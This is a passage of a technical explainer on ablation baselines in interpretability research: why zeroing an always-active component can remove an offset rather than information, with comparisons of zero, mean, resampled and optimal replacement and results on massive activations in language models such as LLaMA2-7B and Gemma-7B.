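# Ablating features that are always active: zero, mean, resampled and distribution-matched replacement

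## What ablation measures, and when zero is not "off"

Ablation is a way to find out what a part of a neural network does. A researcher overwrites that part's output with another value as the network runs and measures how the network's behaviour changes. Ablation is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. Researchers use it on language models, image classifiers and agents that learn to navigate mazes.

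A network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The activation of any part of the network is the number, or list of numbers, it produces on a given input. A component is any part whose activation a researcher can overwrite, such as a single neuron, an attention head (which moves information from one word of a text to another in a language model), or a whole layer. The baseline is the value that replaces the activation.

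The simplest baseline is zero, which is meant to switch a component off. It does so for a component that is inactive most of the time, but if a component's activation never comes near zero, setting it to zero may do something quite different.

### How an ablation runs

An ablation compares two runs of a network on the same input. In the first, the researcher leaves the network unchanged. In the second, the researcher replaces the chosen component's activation with the baseline, and the later layers compute as usual from the altered value. The researcher then averages the difference between the two outputs over many inputs.

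Sometimes the baseline comes from running the model on a different input. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model handles the landmark, they would run it on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations. They would then run it again on the Colosseum sentence, replacing one layer's activations with the saved ones. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, that layer carries information about which landmark the sentence names. They would repeat this for every other layer.

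The ablation effect is a subtraction:

ablation effect = performance with the component overwritten − performance without the overwriting

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure performance as a loss, which grows as predictions get worse, so a positive effect means damage. If performance is measured as accuracy instead, damage gives a negative effect, so a fall from 90% to 70% is an effect of −20 points. Their loss compares the ablated network's predictions with the intact network's rather than with the correct answers, so any departure from normal behaviour raises it, even one that makes the predictions more accurate.

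The size of this effect is only a rough guide to the component's importance, although people commonly treat the two as the same. One reason is that later layers react to the change. In some language models, when a researcher ablates an attention head that supplies the right name in a sentence, a later backup head takes over part of the job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 70% of what the first head had contributed. At that rate, ablating a head that normally adds 10 units to the right answer's score would lower the score by only 3.

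*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out that ablation results depend on the replacement value, the performance metric and the set of reference inputs, and that researchers often leave these choices implicit.

### From lesions to causal interventions

Ablation is much older than neural networks. In the nineteenth century, the physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' nervous systems and observed what the animals could no longer do. Paul Broca traced articulate speech to one region of the human brain, and *A robust role for motor cortex* credits that work with starting the tradition of inferring function from the site of an injury. The same review warns that the classic lesions were crude, because a knife or a water jet also destroys nerve fibres that only pass through the area. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence,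 brought the word "ablation" to computer systems in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition.

Neuroscientists have also encountered a problem similar to that of zero ablation. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana, Bounds et al., 2025) uses a distinction from earlier work on songbirds between "instructive" brain areas, which supply information that the behaviour needs, and "permissive" areas, which supply only a steady background level of excitation or inhibition that some other area needs to work properly. Abruptly silencing either kind ruins the behaviour, so this test cannot tell them apart.

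To test whether the primary visual cortex was instructive or merely permissive, Quintana and colleagues silenced it in mice that had learned to detect faint visual patterns. Silencing it briefly on some trials severely impaired the mice. When the researchers kept it silent for whole sessions, the mice largely recovered by the first full day, but the deficit returned when brief silencing resumed. The researchers concluded that the area was instructive, because if it had been merely permissive, the rest of the brain should by then have adjusted to its absence.

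An experimenter can't run that test on a trained network in the ordinary way, because the weights stay fixed during the experiment and the later layers never readjust to a missing background level. But the experimenter can supply the background level by hand and remove only the information, which a neuroscientist mostly can't do.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formalizes ablation by treating a network as a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from the others. A "hard intervention" replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, such as setting a neuron to zero or to 7. Because the experimenter imposes the value, the resulting change in output is caused by the intervention, not merely correlated with it.

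The experiment always compares the effect of this constant with the effect of the activation that would have occurred. The simplest high-level model that Geiger and colleagues use for ablation has a single switch with two positions, intact and ablated. Zeros and averages both count as "ablated", so the model does not distinguish between these baselines. They add that an ablation can test whether a network uses a concept but does not show how the network uses it.

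### Offset and variation

A component's activation on an input x is a(x) = μ + v(x). The offset, μ, is the average activation over a set of inputs. The variation, v(x), averages to zero over those inputs, and its standard deviation, σ, gives its typical size. A component is always active if its activations, positive or negative, stay away from zero on all the inputs studied.

Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* has a good example, an activation that always lies between 100 and 102. Suppose a later neuron multiplies this activation by a weight w and adds a constant b, its bias. The sum is

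w·a(x) + b = (w·μ + b) + w·v(x)

The bracketed term is the same for every input, so the offset acts as extra bias for the later neuron. With w = 0.5, ordinary inputs change the sum by at most 0.5 in either direction, while setting the activation to zero changes it by about 50. Nanda writes that zeroing such an activation "may break everything on all tasks", whether or not its small variations carried useful information.

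The same decomposition appears in work on sparse autoencoders, which are learned dictionaries that express a network's activations as sums of a few directions. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies networks whose activations have a large offset. The term w·μ pushes many dictionary entries so far below their threshold that they never activate. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, around 75% of the entries were dead by the end of training. Subtracting the offset at the start kept the number of dead entries near zero.

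Three cases are worth keeping apart, and the ratio σ/|μ|, the coefficient of variation, sorts them.

- A near-constant component acts like a bias term. If the values in Nanda's example spread evenly between 100 and 102, the ratio is about 0.006. The "massive activations" of language models, a handful of very large and almost fixed values, belong here.
- A component may vary around a large offset. With an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 0.2. The component supplies a steady level and also carries information on top of it.
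- A component may be silent on most inputs. If it takes the value 5 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.05, its standard deviation is about 0.5, and the ratio is about 10. Zero is its ordinary state.

The ratio also indicates what a zero ablation will mostly pick up. Setting an activation z to zero changes the output by roughly −z·Γ, where Γ is the slope of the output with respect to z. Averaged over inputs, this splits into a part that comes from the averages of z and Γ and a part that comes from their varying together. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives the size of the second part relative to the first as

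|correlation of z and Γ| × (σ/|μ| of z) × (σ/|μ| of Γ)

If the slope's standard deviation equals its average, the last factor is 1. For the near-constant component, variation can then contribute at most 0.6% as much as the offset, so the average effect of zeroing it comes almost entirely from removing the offset. For the component that fires once in a hundred inputs, variation can contribute up to ten times as much as the offset.

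A feature that is often active can still be at or near zero on many inputs. For example, a "dense" latent in a sparse autoencoder might fire on 60% of words, but it is exactly zero on the other 40%, so later layers often receive that value. A neuron whose activations spread smoothly from −5 to 5 is non-zero on practically every input, but its value is still regularly close to zero.

If a component takes only the values +5 and −5, equally often, its average is zero, even though it never comes near zero. Replacing it with its average is then the same as replacing it with zero, and no more natural. Nanda's glossary gives a two-dimensional example, in which the activations lie on a circle and their average is the centre, where there are no activations. A researcher can't detect this problem from the offset and the standard deviation, and has to look at how the values are distributed.

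The size of offsets varies from model to model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the accuracy models lose when units that respond to grammar are set to zero with the accuracy they lose when the same units are set to their average on grammatical sentences. The two sets of losses correlated at 0.988 or above in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2.

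The five models with close agreement have average activations of around 0.0001 or less, whereas GPT-2's averages often differ significantly from zero. One would expect this pattern if offsets drive the disagreement, though seven models is a small sample. In those five models, zero and the average were practically the same number, so their close agreement is not evidence that either value was harmless.

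### The missing-input problem

Researchers who explain a network's predictions by its inputs faced the same problem earlier. Feature attribution methods score how much each input feature, such as a pixel or a blood test, contributes to a prediction. Many of them need a baseline value to represent the feature's absence. Integrated gradients, a widely used method, multiplies the feature's difference from its baseline value by the slope of the output with respect to that feature, accumulated along a straight path from the baseline input to the real one.

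*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) considers a zero baseline for a medical model that has learned the dangers of low blood sugar. A blood sugar of zero means that the patient is dying, not that the value is unknown. If a patient had that reading, the method would give blood sugar no importance, because the reading would equal the baseline. Similarly, with an all-black baseline image, the method cannot mark black pixels as important, even when they make up the object in the picture.

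Sturmfels and colleagues examine the alternatives and find that each relies on its own assumption. Using a blurred copy of the image favours fine detail, since blurring hardly changes smooth regions. Random pixels lack the similarity between neighbours found in real images. Averaging over many real images from the training data avoids a fixed colour, but the researcher must still choose which distribution represents absence. They don't name a best baseline. They also take seriously the objection that when deleting pixels lowers performance, the cause may be the strangeness of the altered image rather than the loss of informative pixels.

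The problem is harder to notice inside a network. Anyone with some medical knowledge can see that a blood sugar of zero is alarming, but we have no comparable knowledge about the 300th neuron of the tenth layer, so we have to measure its activations to learn whether zero is a normal value.

### The baselines and the questions they answer

Interpretability researchers have settled on a handful of baselines. Each answers a somewhat different question.

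| Method | What the researcher writes in | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0, or a list of zeros | What if this component contributed nothing at all? |
| Mean ablation | The component's average activation over a stated set of inputs | What if it kept its usual level but carried no information about the present input? |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that least harms the model's performance | How well could the model do, at best, without information from this component? |
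| Resample ablation | The activation the same component produced on another input | What if this component alone had received a different input? |
| Counterfactual ablation | The activation from a paired input that differs only in the information under study | Does the component carry this particular piece of information? |
| Distribution-matched replacement | A draw from a distribution built to resemble the component's natural activations | What if its activity looked typical but had no connection with the input? |

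The last row covers several methods. For example, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) draws each entry of an attention head's activation from a normal distribution with that entry's mean and standard deviation over 96 calibration prompts.

Li and Janson call an ablation "total" when the replacement value is independent of the current input. Every method in the table qualifies except counterfactual ablation, whose paired input shares most of its words with the original and so may let useful information through. Total ablations all delete everything the component conveyed about the input, but they differ in the value they insert. Li and Janson call the harm from the inserted value "spoofing". The value may make the network treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the remaining activations, creating a combination that never occurred in training. The measured effect includes both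 deletion and spoofing, and the subtraction cannot separate them.

Papers disagree about using zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model", with no reason to expect it to be neutral, although its main experiments use zero and a second round repeats them with averages. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, zeroed groups of attention heads in mathematical reasoning models. They defend zeroing as a way to measure how benchmark scores change when a head's whole contribution is removed. They do not claim that zero is the only correct baseline, and they grant that averages or counterfactual values are often preferable for tracing a mechanism on tightly controlled prompts.

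A network without a given head is well defined, and zero ablation measures how it performs. But if the head was always active, removing it also removes an offset that every later layer adapted to during training, so a drop in the network's score does not show that the head carried any information about the problem being solved.

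## Setting the activation to zero

Zeroing an always-active component removes its offset as well as its variation, so it can do far more damage than losing the information alone would.

### The error each baseline causes

Suppose a later layer multiplies the activation a(x) = μ + v(x) by a weight w and adds the product to a sum. If a researcher replaces the activation with a constant c, the sum changes by

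w·(c − μ − v(x))

Squaring this change and averaging it over inputs gives a measure of its typical size. The cross term, −2·(c − μ)·v(x), drops out because v(x) averages to zero, which leaves

average squared error = w²·[(c − μ)² + σ²]

Zero ablation sets c = 0, which gives an error of w²(μ² + σ²). Mean ablation sets c = μ, which gives an error of w²σ², the smallest possible with a constant. A different constant may still increase the whole network's loss by less.

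An independent resample replaces the activation with μ + v(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random. The μ terms cancel, so the sum changes by w·(v(x′) − v(x)). Since v(x) and v(x′) are independent, their variances add, and the average squared error is 2w²σ², twice the error from replacing the activation with its mean.

The error from replacing the activation with zero, divided by the error from replacing it with the mean, is 1 + (μ/σ)². This ratio is about 30,000 for an activation spread evenly between 100 and 102, and 26 for one with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. For the component that fires once in a hundred inputs, it is 1.01, so the choice between zero and the mean hardly matters there.

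### A ranking that reverses

Consider a network whose output is y = A + B, where A is always 10 and B is equally often 0 or 2. B therefore has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The average squared errors in y are:

| Component overwritten | Zero | Mean | Independent resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Zeroing A always shifts the output by 10. Zeroing B shifts it by 0 or 2, for an average squared error of 2. Replacing A with its mean or a resampled value leaves it unchanged. For B, the mean is always off by 1, while a resampled value is correct half the time and off by 2 the other half.

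A is 50 times as important as B under zero ablation, but it has no importance under the other two methods, where only B matters. Both results are correct, because removing A would make y wrong, but replacing A with the constant 10 would never change y.

The problem is worse if the next unit has a threshold and fires only when y is above 11. Normally it fires exactly when B is 2. With A set to zero, y is 0 or 2 and the unit never fires, so the network loses B's information even though B is unchanged. A researcher who saw only the final output might conclude that A had carried this information.

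### Four numbers in LLaMA2-7B

Early evidence that something similar happens in language models came from an experiment on a few extreme values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model keeps for each token (a word or piece of a word) and that each layer adds to. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the hidden states for a short sentence contain about 40,000 numbers with a median size of about 0.2, and at most four of them are far larger than the rest.

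The largest of these values averaged 2556.8 across 100 text sequences, with a standard deviation of 141.0. The second largest averaged −1507.0, with a standard deviation of 83.0. Zeroing the largest value gives about 330 times the squared error of replacing it with its mean, according to the formula above.

The researchers overwrote the massive activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run normally. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model's prediction is spread across, so lower is better. On Wikipedia text, the intact model had a perplexity of 5.47. Setting the massive activations to zero made perplexity infinite and reduced average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their means left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. In the larger LLaMA2-13B, perplexity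 rose from 4.88 to 5,729 with zeros and stayed at 4.88 with means.

Sun, Chen and colleagues also zeroed an equal number of activations of about median size, and performance did not drop. This is a weak control, because it changed those activations by a few tenths rather than by thousands. Replacing the large activations with their mean is a better control, because it changes the same activations as the original ablation but removes only their variation. Performance did not measurably drop, so the damage from zeroing came from removing the offset.

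These activations are always active, but only in certain places. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in two fixed dimensions of the hidden state, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. A researcher who wants to replace them with their mean therefore has to average over only the tokens where they occur. If one token in 4,096 has the value 2,500 in some dimension and the rest are near zero, the average over all tokens is about 0.6. Replacing the 2,500 with 0.6 would be practically the same as setting it to zero.

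### The same test on more models

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on a much wider range of models. They computed separate averages for first tokens and for later ones, which avoids the problem just described. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
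|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,440.82 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Replacing the activation with its mean was harmless in all of these models, but setting it to zero caused anything from slight degradation to total collapse. In three older models, GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B, zeroing changed perplexity by no more than about half a percent.

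A model that assigned equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of about 256,000 would have a perplexity of about 256,000. A model that only lacked information, and whose predictions reflected that uncertainty, should do no worse. After the ablation, Gemma-7B's perplexity was about 10¹⁹ times higher than this, so it was confidently predicting the wrong tokens. Most of that damage must come from the inserted value, an effect that Li and Janson call spoofing.

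Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would break. They noticed a weak tendency for the damage to be worst in models whose massive activations rise abruptly in the first few layers, stay level, and fall abruptly at the end. LLaMA-2-7B fits this pattern. In Falcon-2-11B, the values climb in several steps. Gemma-7B is an exception, since its largest values come in a spike at the last layer.

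### What normalisation does to a zero

Part of the damage comes from normalisation, which the linear formula leaves out. Most language models normalise a token's hidden state before each layer processes it. RMSNorm, the version used in the Llama models, divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries, so changing one entry changes all the others.

Suppose a token's activation vector has 4,096 entries, one equal to 2,500 and the rest equal to 0.2. The root mean square is about 39, so after normalisation the large entry is 64 and the others are about 0.005. Setting the large entry to zero reduces the root mean square to 0.2, so the other entries become 1 after normalisation. The next layer then receives 4,095 numbers that are each about 200 times larger than before.

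Setting the activation to its mean has almost no such effect. If the large entry was 2,641 and the researcher replaces it with 2,500, the other entries grow by less than 6% and remain tiny. This helps explain why Sun, Chen and colleagues could remove variation with a standard deviation of 141, hundreds of times the size of an ordinary activation, without visible harm to the model.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main job of such outliers is rescaling. The paper also describes dimensions that are large at nearly every token, and so are always active in the full sense. In one of the models, the learned weight applied to such a dimension just after normalisation was as low as 0.004, while most other weights were close to 1, so very little of the large value reaches the next layer. Under the linear formula, zeroing this dimension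 should have little effect because w is small, but the formula omits the resulting rescaling of all the other dimensions.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace how massive activations affect later layers. After normalisation, the large entries dominate, so different tokens end up with nearly the same vector. Attention heads can use this constant vector as a default target when they have nothing useful to attend to, a pattern known as an attention sink. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) tests this constancy directly and reports that fixed vectors could replace the normalised ones with no loss of performance.

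These results don't show that a network needs massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that an extra normalisation step after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. Replacing normalisation with Dynamic Tanh, a function that treats each entry separately, cut the largest activation to 153 at a perplexity of 10.0. With the same replacement, Qiu and colleagues' model trained stably only at a low learning rate and ended with a loss 0.259 higher. Even if the more favourable results hold, a network trained with an offset depends on it, and zero ablation measures that dependence.

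### Why some models survive

Normalisation explains how zeroing can do so much harm, but not why the harm varies so much between models. Every model that Owen and colleagues intervened on had activations at least 1,000 times the median. In a hidden state with 4,096 entries, a value that large would usually dominate the root mean square, so the rescaling should have been severe in the robust models too.

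The placement of the normalisation step does not predict how zeroing affects a model either. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) reports that Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 normalise both the inputs and the outputs of their modules. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo 2. In their tests on Gemma 3, zeroing massive activations raised the perplexity of Gemma-3-4B from 6.88 to 172.25, but raised that of Gemma-3-12B only from 5.49 to 5.52.

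A more promising explanation is that some networks restore the offset after it is removed. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or two early blocks create the massive activations in Llama and Qwen models. Later blocks add amounts typically two to three orders of magnitude smaller, until a late block cancels the large values. If a researcher zeroes these values after the early block, nothing restores them. In Falcon-2-11B, where the values build up in several steps, the later steps may restore much of what the ablation removed. Owen and colleagues did not test this, but it would explain the weak pattern they found.

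Li (2026) tested a harsher intervention in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, holding three massive dimensions at zero or at their median in every layer, for all tokens. In Llama-3-8B, average attention to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049. In GPT-2 and Pythia, which use a different normalisation, LayerNorm, the attention sink remained. But the loss rose steeply in all three models, from 3.2–3.8 to 8.3–14.1, while holding three random dimensions raised it by at most 0.18.

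So zeroing GPT-2's massive activations at one layer does little damage, whereas removing those dimensions everywhere is much more harmful. This would be expected if later layers rebuild the offset. However, Li's intervention also removed whatever those dimensions carried at ordinary tokens, and the sample was only eight sequences.

### Offsets that set thresholds

Removing an offset can matter even if the offset isn't massive. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, averaged Phi-2's hidden state over ordinary text, excluding the first 16 tokens of each document, where the attention sink lies. Each layer of Phi-2 has thousands of hidden units that fire when their summed input is high enough. At the middle layers, the average hidden state contributes a constant negative amount to the input of almost all these units, about 50 times as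 large as their own bias parameters.

The threshold therefore comes almost entirely from the w·μ term. When Tuomi removed the hidden state's component along the average direction at layer 10, the share of strongly active units rose from about 1% to nearly 10%. Removing an equally large component along a random direction raised it by only 0.15 percentage points. This control matches the size of the change, unlike the median-sized control in the LLaMA2 experiment. When Tuomi moved the component onto a random direction instead of deleting it, the units fired almost as much as they did after removal, so the component's direction matters, not just its size.

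Tuomi also found that every layer adds a little along the average direction, so the offset builds up again after being removed at one layer. When Tuomi blocked this recovery as well, the damage to the model's predictions was close to catastrophic. This is direct evidence that a network can restore an offset, though not a massive one.

Owen and colleagues found that zeroing massive activations had little effect on some models, including Phi-2. Phi-2 relies heavily on a different offset, so a researcher who ran only this test might wrongly conclude that it does not rely on offsets.

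Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, make the related argument that a massive activation can push a unit's summed input far from the point where the unit switches on or off, so small changes to the input flip fewer units. In a small GPT model, zeroing the four largest activations cut accuracy from 63.48% to 25.98%, and the share of predictions that survived a small, deliberate change to the input fell from 59.38% to 1.95%. Zeroing four random activations changed both figures by about two points or less. The study did not test replacement with the mean, so it does not by itself show whether the robustness came from the offset or from the variation.

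### The case for zero

Like zero ablation, mean ablation can mislead when used alone. If Sun, Chen and colleagues had used only the mean, they would have seen no effect on LLaMA2-7B and might have dismissed massive activations as unimportant. Setting these activations to zero showed that the model cannot work without them. Both results are needed to identify the activations as a bias.

Running both zero and mean ablation therefore separates the two losses with little computation. In the linear case, subtracting the mean-ablation error from the zero-ablation error leaves w²μ², the contribution of the offset. Thresholds and normalisation make the subtraction inexact in a real network, but a large difference still shows that the network depends on the offset.

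Zero is also the right value for some practical questions. An engineer may delete a component to make a network smaller, and zero ablation shows how the network will perform without it. If the engineer also adds the component's average output to the next layer's bias, mean ablation predicts performance better.

The strongest reason for setting an activation to zero applies to units that are usually off. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so zero is often its most common value. Many language models use smoother functions, but their hidden units can also be inactive most of the time. In Phi-2, the median unit is positive at only 7.6% of positions. Zero is close to the usual value of such a unit, even though the hidden state that feeds it has a large offset. Zero can therefore be a typical value for some components of a network and an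 extreme value for others.

Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) counter in *Circuit Breaking* that a zero can be so unusual that it sends "a strong idiosyncratic signal" to the next component, while the mean is the best general guess if the true value is missing. In some agents, zero may itself be a meaningful value.

Zero and mean replacement were both tried in a search for connections to cut in GPT-2 so that it would produce less toxic text. The search selected 12 of the model's 11,611 connections with zeros and 84 with means. Cutting either set reduced toxicity without much harm to ordinary text. Zeros may have needed fewer cuts because each one disturbed the network more, but the two searches used slightly different settings, so the counts are not directly comparable.

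### When zero does less damage than the mean

*On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) compared replacing activations with zeros and with means in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers overwrote more and more of the networks' feature maps, which are grids of activations that record where in an image some pattern occurs. Accuracy fell significantly less with zeros than with means, so they used zeros in the rest of the study.

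This result seems to contradict the formula, in which the mean always has the smaller squared error. Morcos and colleagues do not explain it, but several properties of their networks could.

The network used ReLUs in every layer except the output. Suppose a unit is 0 on 90% of images and 10 on the rest, so its average is 1. Replacing its activation with zero gives a mean squared error of 10, and replacing it with the mean gives 9. But zero is exactly right on 90% of images, while the mean is wrong on all of them. If the later layers can tolerate losing an occasional signal but not receiving a constant false one, zero will do less harm to accuracy, which depends only on which class gets the highest score.

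Their networks also used batch normalisation, which usually sits just before the ReLU and centres its inputs. If those inputs follow a normal distribution around zero, the unit outputs exactly zero half the time. By the formula, replacing the activation with zero then gives about 1.5 times the error of replacing it with the mean, compared with 330 times for the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B. Small differences in how the later layers respond could easily outweigh a 1.5-fold difference in error.

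After training, batch normalisation normally rescales each feature map by fixed amounts stored from the training data. Zeroing one map therefore doesn't inflate all the others, as zeroing a massive activation does under RMSNorm.

The way Morcos and colleagues computed the mean may also have hurt the results of mean replacement. They averaged each position of a feature map separately, which produces a blurred pattern that probably matches no real image. A map of zeros means only that the feature's pattern is absent, which is true of many images. Because they overwrote many maps at once, the later layers received weak signs of many patterns together, a combination that no photograph would produce.

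One could test these explanations by overwriting the feature maps one at a time and grouping them by how often they are naturally zero. If the ReLU explanation is correct, the advantage of overwriting with zero should shrink for maps that are zero less often, and reverse for maps that are almost never zero.

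## Replacing the activation with a better constant: the mean and the optimum

Every mean ablation requires choosing what to average over. Morcos and colleagues averaged each feature map position by position. Averaging each map as a whole might have changed the result of their comparison with zero.

### Choosing what to average

Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs, measured in the unaltered network. This keeps the part of the activation that is constant across the reference set and removes the rest.

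A component of a language model produces an activation at every token. Pooling all positions into one average fails when a few positions hold extreme values, as with massive activations. Averaging each position separately causes a different problem when prompts vary in length, as Li and Janson found. If only one prompt in the set has a 21st token, the average at position 21 is that prompt's own activation, and inserting it restores the information that the ablation was meant to remove. They therefore averaged each position separately up to the length of the shortest prompt and pooled all later positions.

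The same question arises for pixels in image networks. Suppose a feature map has four cells, with an 8 in the cell where an object appears and 0 in the others. If the object is at the top right in 70% of images and in each of the other cells in 10%, the cell-by-cell averages are 5.6 at the top right and 0.8 elsewhere. Replacing the map with these averages gives the later layers a weakened signal of an object at the top right. Averaging over the whole map gives 2 in every cell, which favours no location but doesn't resemble any real map.

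The choice of reference inputs matters most. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2-small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is the name that occurs only once, so the model has to use the repetition of the other name. Every prompt in the task repeats a name, so an average over these prompts would preserve the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over prompts with three unrelated names. They also computed a separate average for each sentence template to keep the grammatical information constant.

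Suppose a component outputs 10 when a name is repeated and 0 when it isn't. It always outputs 10 on the task's own prompts, so replacing it with its average over those prompts changes nothing. Its average over prompts with three different names is 0, and inserting that value removes the signal the model needs. A component can therefore be always active on a narrow set of inputs but mostly inactive on a wider one, and what looks like a fixed offset on the narrow set may carry information on the wider set. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* took the same precaution when it repeated its experiments with means, averaging over altered versions of the task's inputs.

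### What mean ablation cannot detect

Mean ablation has no effect on a component that never varies, such as A in the earlier A + B example, even if the network fails without it. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, writes out where the dependence goes. If the next layer multiplies a unit's activation by weights w and adds a bias b, then fixing the unit at a constant c is the same as deleting the unit and changing the bias to

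b′ = b + c·w

A mean-ablated network is thus a smaller network with a corrected bias.

In the linear case, the error from mean ablation depends on the outgoing weights as well as the activation's variance, so variance alone is a poor guide to importance. Multiplying a ReLU unit's activation by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's output unchanged but raises the variance 10,000-fold. Asiaee used each unit's variance to choose which half of a small image classifier's units to keep, then rescaled the units by random factors between 0.01 and 100 and chose again. The two choices overlapped about as much as two random halves would. When the units were chosen by a score that also included the weights, the two choices were identical.

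Mean-ablating a component that does vary can also have little effect for reasons unrelated to the component's usual role. *MURANO* (2026) reports replacing three of GPT-2-small's "name mover" heads, which attend strongly to the correct name, with their means. The margin by which the model preferred the right name to the wrong one rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. The backup heads described earlier may well have taken over. As *MURANO* notes, the result doesn't show that the three heads are necessary, but they could still contribute to the intact model's output.

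Some researchers have decided against mean ablation because its effects were too small to be useful. In a pilot on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, Park and colleagues compared matched sets of five attention heads and found that mean ablation often separated the sets only weakly, which is one reason they used zero ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports problems with both baselines on a test of grammatical agreement. Mean ablation shrank the gains being compared to about 0.001, while zero ablation cut the accuracy of the circuits under study to between 0.33 and 0.51.

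### An activation with two values

Mean ablation can also err in the other direction and do damage of its own. Suppose a component's activation, a, is equally often 9 or 11, and the network's output is y = (a − 8)². The output is then 1 or 9. The mean activation is 10, which the component never produces. Replacing a with 10 gives an output of 4, which the intact network never produces.

| Replacement for a | Resulting y | Average squared error in y |
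|---|---|---|
| Zero | 64 | 3,497 |
| Mean, 10 | 4 | 17 |
| Resample, 9 or 11 | 1 or 9 | 32 |
| Best constant, about 10.24 | 5 | 16 |

A resampled value is correct half the time and puts the output off by 8 the other half. The mean gives a smaller squared error, but it isn't the best constant. Squared error is smallest when the output is 5, the average of 1 and 9. The curve bends upwards, so the mean activation gives an output below 5, and the best constant is slightly above the mean, at 8 + √5.

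The difference between 17 and 16 is trivial, but it could be large in a less smooth network. For example, a later unit that fires only when a is between 9.5 and 10.5 would never fire on normal inputs but would fire on every input after mean ablation, which could affect the rest of the network.

### Finding the best constant

Li and Janson start from the question of how well a model could perform a task without information from a given component. To answer it, they change nothing except that component. Among all total ablations, in which the replacement doesn't depend on the input, they choose the one that does the least harm:

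a* = the constant a that minimises E[ L( M(X; a), M(X) ) ]

Here M(X) is the intact model's prediction on input X, M(X; a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, L is the loss between the two, and E averages over the task's inputs.

They choose the least harmful value because they want to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two inputs and two labels and relies entirely on one component. Without that component's information, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of one half. Its loss, measured as the KL divergence (a standard distance between two sets of probabilities), would be ln 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. The component carries no information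 about the actual input in either case, but the inserted activation also gives the classifier false information, which makes the loss infinite.

No total ablation can have a lower average loss than the best constant, a*. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component is fixed at a. A total ablation draws the replacement from some distribution, independently of the input. Each draw a has an average loss of g(a), so the overall loss is an average of values of g, which can't be lower than the smallest value, g(a*). In the example above, g(9) and g(11) are both 32, so resampling gives 32, while g(10.24) is 16.

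The argument fails if the replacement depends on the input, because the researcher could then choose replacements that suit particular inputs, so counterfactual ablation can do less damage than the best constant.

In most networks there is no exact formula for a*, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent. They start at the mean and run the model on a batch with that constant in place. They then calculate how a small change in the constant would affect the loss, and move the constant in the direction that lowers it. They repeat this many times, keeping the model's weights fixed. In the example, the slope of g at the mean is −8. A step of 0.01 times the slope moves the constant from 10 to 10.08, and the error falls from 17 to about 16.45.

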